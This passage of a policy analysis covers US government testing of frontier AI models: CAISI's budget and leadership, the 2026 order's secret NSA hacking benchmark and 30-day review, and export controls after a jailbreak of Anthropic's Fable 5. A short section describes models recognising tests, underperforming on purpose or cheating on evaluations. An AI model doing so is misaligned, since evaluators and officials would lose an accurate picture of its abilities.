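Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into helping a model perform well. When CAISI gave models mathematics problems without a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied, the scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI's scores on a well-known set of programming tasks tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably, it thinks, because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text that models may produce. These tests have clear right answers, and the effect could be larger in a long hacking operation, where a model needs good tools and many attempts. In the British test of Mythos Preview described in the first section, the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

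A planned launch date limits how long testers can look for a better setup. The two institutes warned in late 2024 that they had worked with limited time and resources, and called their findings preliminary.

Tests that underestimate a model's abilities can still be useful. Officials often want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than existing ones, and they can compare the models by giving them all the same tests under the same conditions. The comparison is still useful if the tests underestimate every model by about the same amount. It becomes unreliable when a new model needs different tools or instructions to perform at its best, which is most likely when the model is unlike its predecessors. A lower bound on a model's abilities can also be enough to act on. OpenAI didn't need to find the limits of Astra's hacking ability to decide that the model had passed the company's "Critical"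 threshold.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested, and developers have reported models mentioning it in their written reasoning. A model could then behave better than it would with real customers, or deliberately do badly on a task so that testers think it is less capable. This is a bigger problem for tests of behavior, such as whether a model would deceive its user, than for tests of ability, because a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested.

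Testers can make the tasks more realistic, read the model's reasoning, or train it briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Each helps, but none is conclusive, and a model good enough at spotting tests might spot the improved ones too. A passing score can also be misleading if the model finds a way to pass without doing the task. The center has published a research post on this, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", which NIST lists on the center's page.

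Testing is also difficult because a developer can strengthen or weaken its filters the day after a test, and users will look for new jailbreaks as soon as they get the model. Sexton describes how another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, after officials had evaluated it. CAISI's agreements also allow it to test models after release, and the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent shows that this can work well when the company controls the product.

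That reply doesn't help with open-weight models, since anyone with a copy can remove the refusals. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts. For open-weight models, the ability score matters much more than the safeguard score.

The testing itself also needs safeguards, since some evaluations in 2026 affected systems outside the test environment.

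Together, these limits make a bad result much more informative than a good one. The developer and the government learn something definite when testers find that a model can do something dangerous, but finding nothing gives only some reassurance, depending on how hard the testers looked. This is a problem for any policy that treats a clean test as proof of safety. It is also a problem for outsiders, who can't judge how hard the testers looked unless someone publishes the details.

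### Who gets to see the results

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the 2026 order, including its classified benchmark. The Wall Street Journal reported this on June 9, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story.

In a letter of June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to reconsider (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and to publish as much as possible.

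The pause was not complete. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but quotes Z.ai's stock market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have finished it at least five weeks after the reported instruction. The report dealt mainly with a Chinese model that anyone could already download. DualChem came out in October, but Scale published it rather than CAISI. By November 8 the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

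It is reasonable to leave some details out of a report or delay it by a few weeks, but not to withhold the results entirely. Criminals could learn from a detailed report which model to use and what to ask it, and publishing the tasks would spoil them for later tests. Companies might also share less if they expected every weakness to become public before they had fixed it. CAISI published scores, margins of error and descriptions of its methods for GLM-5.2 and three American models without publishing any exploits.

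Secrecy mostly hurts people who have to decide whether to trust a model. A hospital choosing an AI system, or a member of Congress deciding whether prerelease testing is worth paying for, can read CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 but not its prerelease findings on a new American model. Many more American businesses are likely to depend on the American model.

### Names, leaders and the White House

The center has had three names in three years. The first change, on June 3, 2025, removed "safety". Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk, but also said the center would make sure AI systems stayed secure.

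The center's mission changed less than the rhetoric did, and it kept testing American models for dangerous abilities. It also took on more work related to foreign competition, such as looking for hidden behavior in Chinese models, and a duty to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. That duty is in tension with testing, because the same office that looks for dangers in American models now also represents their makers' interests abroad.

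The center probably changed its name to CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence", around the start of October 2026. Leong reported on September 30 in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026) that President Trump had ordered the new term for AI. The center was using the new name by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Its leaders have changed even faster. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over late that month. He resigned on July 20, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. The Commerce Department gave no reason. It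 promised a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Quartz (2026), and made Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, acting director. Raman still held the post more than three months later.

The White House has become more involved in the center's work. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described the arrangement as an informal request that staff report to a White House office.

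Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or bury a finding that embarrasses a favored company, or exaggerate one about a company the president dislikes. Others think the move could bring the center more attention and money. Both outcomes are plausible. CAISI's distance from the White House didn't help it much in June, when people with better access made the decisions about Mythos and Fable. But the reported pause in its public reports also came from the administration, so it is hard to see how moving closer would make the center more open. CAISI has so far had little influence over decisions and little independence in testing, and gaining more of one may mean losing some of the other.

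### What the center can afford

Sources give CAISI's annual budget as either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and the center also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which adds about $5 million a year. Sexton uses the higher figure and considers it too small for reliable, systematic testing.

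The British institute has a budget of about $80 million to $90 million. The Associated Press says CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of that, and Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two comparisons agree if Transformer used the $15 million figure for CAISI. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, although none of the leading American developers is based in Britain.

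IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 43 people and leave nothing for computing. Companies can offer the same people far more than a government salary. CAISI has still attracted some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

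IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI plan assigns it. That includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field, which together come to about two and a half times the center's present budget. A smaller version of the center, which IFP priced at $26 million, could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

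The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which would pay for something like the smaller version. It prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center with its own high-security computing facilities. The center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

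These estimates come from groups that want a bigger center, and they cover more than pretesting. Some of the cost should also fall once the center has built its main tests, which it can reuse, although IFP's suggestion that they could last "many years" looks optimistic. In July 2026 the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's comparison was 57.2%. By early September OpenAI had reported 100% for Astra, though CAISI and OpenAI may have run the test differently. Once every leading model passes a test, officials can no longer use it to tell which one is more dangerous, and the testers have to write harder tasks.

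More money would let CAISI run more attempts, try better tools and prompts, and work on several models at once when companies release them in the same month. These factors determine how much a clean result can be trusted. More money wouldn't give the center the right to see a model or the power to make anyone follow its advice.

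## How the 2026 order selects models and gives the government up to 30 days

Under President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, companies still choose which models to show CAISI. The order added a separate voluntary review, in which the NSA's director sets a secret threshold for hacking ability. A developer whose model passes the threshold can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other organizations.

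### What prompted the order

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model from the public because criminals could have used it to find and exploit unknown software flaws. About 40 organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, even though the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a supplier. The department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use. The NSA therefore had first-hand experience of the model while the White House was deciding what to do about models like it.

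Public accounts of what Mythos did for the NSA are less reliable. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One (2026), a US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA had been red-teaming internal networks. Red teams often start with access that an outside attacker wouldn't have, so the story doesn't show that a foreign hacker could have done as much with the same model.

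Around the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organizations and the government. Officials were already trying to influence who could use a powerful hacking model before its public release, and the order later included a way to influence early access.

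Some early plans went further than the order. Axios reported on May 4 that one would have had the Pentagon safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use. The New York Times reported that the White House was also considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before they went on sale. Some officials preferred to let the government see new models first but not block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order is closest to this last approach.

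### The canceled signing in May

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21. That draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, let developers give the government access for up to 90 days. Some people in the industry had asked for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

The White House called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, campaigned overnight against the draft. Sacks reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and didn't want to get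 in the way of America's lead. Politico gave a different explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies.

On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump urging him to sign the order and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

Trump signed the revised order in private 12 days later. BGR found two notable differences from the draft. The government's window had fallen from 90 days to 30, and the lead agencies now had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, rather than just the director. The second change probably matters little for testing, because the consultation still goes through NIST, which includes CAISI.

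The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay but not the fear that voluntary review would become mandatory. The order's licensing clause was already in the draft, word for word, and hadn't reassured Sacks. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the 2026 order required the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) to build the review within 60 days, by August 1. Another section puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate the repairs, which may explain its role in the review.

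The departments had to start with a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at hacking. They also had to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify what the tests contain or how often officials should update them. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's score.

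It is also unclear who runs the tests. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". That suggests companies could test their own models, but the order doesn't provide for it. To do so, a company would presumably need staff with security clearances and computers approved for classified work.

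The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. The 2023 order's definition also included biological weapons and evasion of human control. CAISI can still test for biological dangers under its own agreements, but the 30-day review isn't designed to look for them.

The NSA's director makes the key decision, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The order refers to this decision as "such a determination" directly after describing the choice of a threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the order doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* interprets the order to mean that the director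 does both. The director probably does both in practice, since few other people know the threshold.

Under this process, the government gets access to a model only if its developer comes forward. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development is covered, give officials access to it and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. A company that suspects its model would pass the threshold can choose not to ask, and the order includes no penalty for that.

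The order gives participating companies some protection by making the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the details to the framework. A company can't enforce the order in court, so a developer worried about theft of its weights would need a separate contract.

The order doesn't define trusted partners either, but it explains why they get early access. A hospital network or a software company, for example, can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers get the same model. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

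The order also doesn't say whether foreign governments can be partners, which Conner lists among the open questions about the framework. The question matters most for Britain, whose testers examined Mythos Preview and have found weaknesses in American models that CAISI isn't known to have found. If American officials could keep a model from the British institute until the review ended, developers might lose some of their most useful outside testing before release.

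The last clause of Section 3 states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because the order also preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Later in June, for example, the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

People who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less both criticized the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to gain influence over other aspects of AI, including what models may output.

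### When the 30 days run

The order counts the window of up to 30 days back from the day when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though many news reports describe it as 30 days before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1. The two readings produce different schedules:

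| Event | The order's text | If the window preceded public release |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start of the 30 days | September 1 | October 2 |
| Trusted partners get the model | October 1 | October 1 |
| The public gets the model | November 1 | November 1 |
| Longest time officials have the model before the public | 61 days | 30 days |

In the second schedule, the partners could get the model a day before the government's window opened, which would defeat the purpose of letting officials see it first. The readings differ unless the developer skips the partner stage and releases the model directly to the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer could keep a model in it for a week or indefinitely.

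The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give officials access for one weekend and still comply with the order's wording. Because the window depends on the developer's plan, it also shrinks if the company brings the partner date forward. The order doesn't provide for an extension if officials need longer, and it doesn't require them to reach a verdict before the window closes.

The process could take longer than 30 days before any partner gets the model. The 30-day window applies to covered frontier models, and officials can't know whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. The order sets no time limit for that test. A developer could save time by asking whether a model is covered while it is still in training, but a model that scores below the threshold in June may score above it when training ends in August.

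### What the August framework reportedly contains

A White House official said the detailed framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document this group saw the current draft and could not establish whether it was final.

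What outsiders know about the contents comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* reported these terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
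- Open models are outside the review, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.
- Officials want versions as close as possible to the one the public will get.
- The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Employees have limited access to the models during the 30 days.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

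The reported definition differs from the order's. The order's definition depends only on whether a model's hacking ability passes a threshold, while the framework's apparently also depends on whether the model is closed and how it compares with the best models. "National security risks" could also cover more than hacking. Officials may use the classified benchmark to judge the risk and the other conditions to narrow the list, but nobody outside the process can confirm that.

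"State of the art" could also make a model's status depend on its competitors. For example, Mythos Preview led CAISI's July comparison on ExploitBench with 57.2%, but Astra had scored 100% by early September. If a state-of-the-art model had to score within 20 points of the leader, Mythos Preview would have qualified in July but not in September, even though it was no worse at writing exploits. A fixed threshold of 50% would have covered it both times. The real benchmark is secret, so these numbers only illustrate the difference.

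A moving standard makes some sense because it keeps the number of reviews manageable, and a new model adds little danger if attackers can already use a better one. But the second reason doesn't hold when only trusted partners can use the best model. Attackers would then be more interested in the second-best model, which might reach the public without a review.

The preference for nearly finished models involves a trade-off. An early version may lack the safeguards that customers will get, so testers can't learn much from it about how well those safeguards work. But if they find a serious problem in a finished model, the developer has less time to fix it and more reason to argue that it isn't serious. Testers would also need a version with the safeguards removed, as in CAISI's evaluations, and the reports don't say whether the framework provides for one.

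Axios doesn't say whose employees have limited access. If the limit applies to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks and fits both the access logs and the order's mention of insider risk. If it applies to the developer's own employees, the review is a much greater burden, because AI companies use their new models to write code and do research, and a month without the model could slow work on the next one. The first reading seems more likely, since the order's protections all concern the government's access, but a company would want to know which is correct before deciding whether to take part.

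The reports also do not specify who owns the secure environment. CAISI tested closed American models through cloud services, so the companies did not have to hand over their weights. If the framework requires a copy of the weights on government computers, developers will have to trust officials with their most valuable property.

### The case for and against secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but has no provision for keeping the framework secret. When Axios asked why the White House wouldn't publish it, the official gave little explanation, saying that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and it remained so in mid-October.

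Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark, since publishing the tests would spoil them and might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA can carry out itself. Even the threshold could help an adversary learn which models American officials consider dangerous. But these arguments don't apply to rules about confidentiality, storage or the length of a review, so officials could publish those rules and keep the tests secret.

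Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the public can't judge whether the benchmark is any good or find out which firms helped to shape the framework. The Next Web similarly complained that developers can't publicly evaluate or challenge the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues against relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can check.

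I think Ibrahim's complaint about the companies is the strongest of these. Three large developers commented on rules that will apply to them and their competitors, while companies that weren't invited to the August meeting couldn't read the resulting text. The text may contain nothing improper, but publishing it is the usual way to reassure people of that, and the White House has given little reason for withholding it.

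### Measuring ability instead of compute

Biden's 2023 order used training compute to decide who had to report, while the 2026 order uses a test of what a model can do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a benchmark that shows when a model has become dangerous as a "sturdier foundation" than Biden's order.

The newer approach uses a clearly better measure, because a test of ability can select models that hack well and leave out those that don't. The 2023 threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, however well they could hack, and would have covered a very large model that was bad at hacking.

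However, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, using a formula that anyone can check. With a secret test, a developer has to guess whether its model is likely to pass and then volunteer it. Companies that already run extensive hacking tests of their own are the most likely to guess correctly, while a less careful company might never realize that it had a model to submit.

Test scores near a threshold are also uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's true ability corresponds to 52%, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The model would score below 50% about one time in four. Poor tools or too few attempts would lower its score and make this more likely. A developer that wanted to avoid the review might therefore have little reason to help testers measure its model's full ability.

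As models improve, officials will also have to decide whether to raise the threshold. Raising it would save work but exempt models that officials had considered dangerous a few months earlier.

The two measures would work better together, with compute as an easy way to choose which models to test and the test results as a better basis for deciding what should happen next. Since compute misses some capable models, officials could also request a test whenever a developer's own results on public hacking tasks matched those of a model already covered. The present order lets officials make that request, but it also lets the developer refuse.

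### The NSA as judge and customer

One objection to the order is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers can't see the standard and have no right of appeal under the order. Many regulators have a similar dual role. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, issues guidance on the evidence it wants from drug companies and then judges that evidence, but it publishes the guidance, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

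The agency also wants to use the models it judges. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and using it to test American military defenses. A separate national security directive in June required intelligence and defense agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay.

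These jobs could conflict. If the agency wants early access to good hacking tools, it has a reason to set the threshold low so that it receives more models. And if a model finds a valuable flaw during the review, the NSA's spies might want to exploit it while its defenders want it fixed. The order requires limits on how officials "use" the models they receive, but the public can't read the framework that determines whether those limits rule out espionage.

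In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". That goes well beyond the order, which concerns only models above the threshold. Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model on classified networks.

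The best argument for the NSA's role is that it knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. CAISI couldn't reproduce that knowledge on its small budget, and some of it is too secret to share. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access, but he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that officials were still fighting inside the White House in June over who should review the models.

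Himes's position seems right. The NSA is the obvious agency to design the hardest tests, but an agency that doesn't want to use the models for spying should have a say in which models the NSA gets. Several offices are reportedly involved in the review, which may help if they can do more than comment.

### Changes since September

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Each accepted four layers of control over its most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as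 a formal choice of self-regulation. Developers remain mainly responsible for checking their models, as they are under the June order.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

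The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. The study will cover biosecurity, which the NSA's benchmark leaves out. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents.

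None of these announcements changed the threshold, the 30-day limit or the NSA's role. Incident reports could still improve prerelease tests by showing officials which dangers earlier tests had missed. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government.

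The review may be tougher in practice than on paper. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei didn't name the models or explain how officials had stopped them.

The same article says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The NSA was responding to the reports about encryption research, so its denial may not settle what happened to the unnamed models. If officials did reject any of those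 models, they went beyond section 3, which gives them early access to models but no power to reject them.

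## Whether voluntary review has become permission to release

Ten days after President Trump signed the 2026 order, the government used export law to take two American models off the market. The new voluntary review played no formal part.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for dangerous help.

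Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required the company to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

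That wording covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only orally.

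Much of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes a harmful request less likely to get through, but it also means that a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's technique was a jailbreak of this kind. It said every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, a foreign spy agency would have gained very little from the technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but officials with a copy of Amazon's report could have checked it, because the other models were already available.

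Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. When members asked about a reported complaint from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

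### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in a post that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a license, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

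The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with them. It will also notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research.

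Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, because he named CAISI as the source of the government's risk assessments. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the letter went out, or Lutnick may have worried more about the model's capabilities than about its safeguards.

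Anthropic's new commitments resemble what the 2026 order invites developers to offer. The company had already let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute help red-team Fable's safeguards before launch. But it made the new commitments while officials were deciding whether it could sell its best product, so they are hard to call voluntary.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

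OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that officials would have to approve each customer individually during the preview.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but didn't put together a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "Critical" threshold that Astra later reached. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text.

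OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said in the same post that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made many changes during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune (2026)). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the company released the model the next day. OpenAI also said it had received a green light.

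A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was probably right legally, since nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by launching to everyone on June 26. But OpenAI evidently didn't think it could simply go ahead, because it called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability".

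### The request about Britain's testers

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until the US had reviewed them. Reuters' summary, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), attributed the news to a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

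The security argument has some merit. If a new model can break into federal networks, the government has reason to want them repaired before copies of the model or test results go abroad. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and withholding models from its institute would delay some of the most useful outside testing.

Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK*, presented the request as an instruction, but it may not explain everything the companies did. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model to the institute, so the first refusal may have had another cause.

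The White House reversed itself within three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, developers can again give the British government early access to their models without falling out with the administration. The policy changed twice in that time, apparently without a published rule for either change.

### The argument that this is de facto licensing

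Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that voluntary review has become permission to release in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps add up to one because the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI complied with its own request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the export controls work as an implicit threat to every later developer.

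People on the right make similar criticisms. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the review "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

A new prescription drug, which really does need a license, makes a useful comparison:

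| | A new drug | Fable 5 after June 12 | GPT-5.6 before July 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal need for consent | Yes | Yes, to serve foreigners | No |
| Public standard | Safe and effective | None | None |
| Deadline for officials | 180 days, by statute | None | None |
| How to contest a refusal | A hearing, then the courts | The courts, on narrow grounds | No formal refusal to contest |

GPT-5.6 was formally the less restricted of the two models, but OpenAI had no standard to meet, no deadline for the review and no decision to challenge, all of which a drug company has.

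### What a developer risks by saying no

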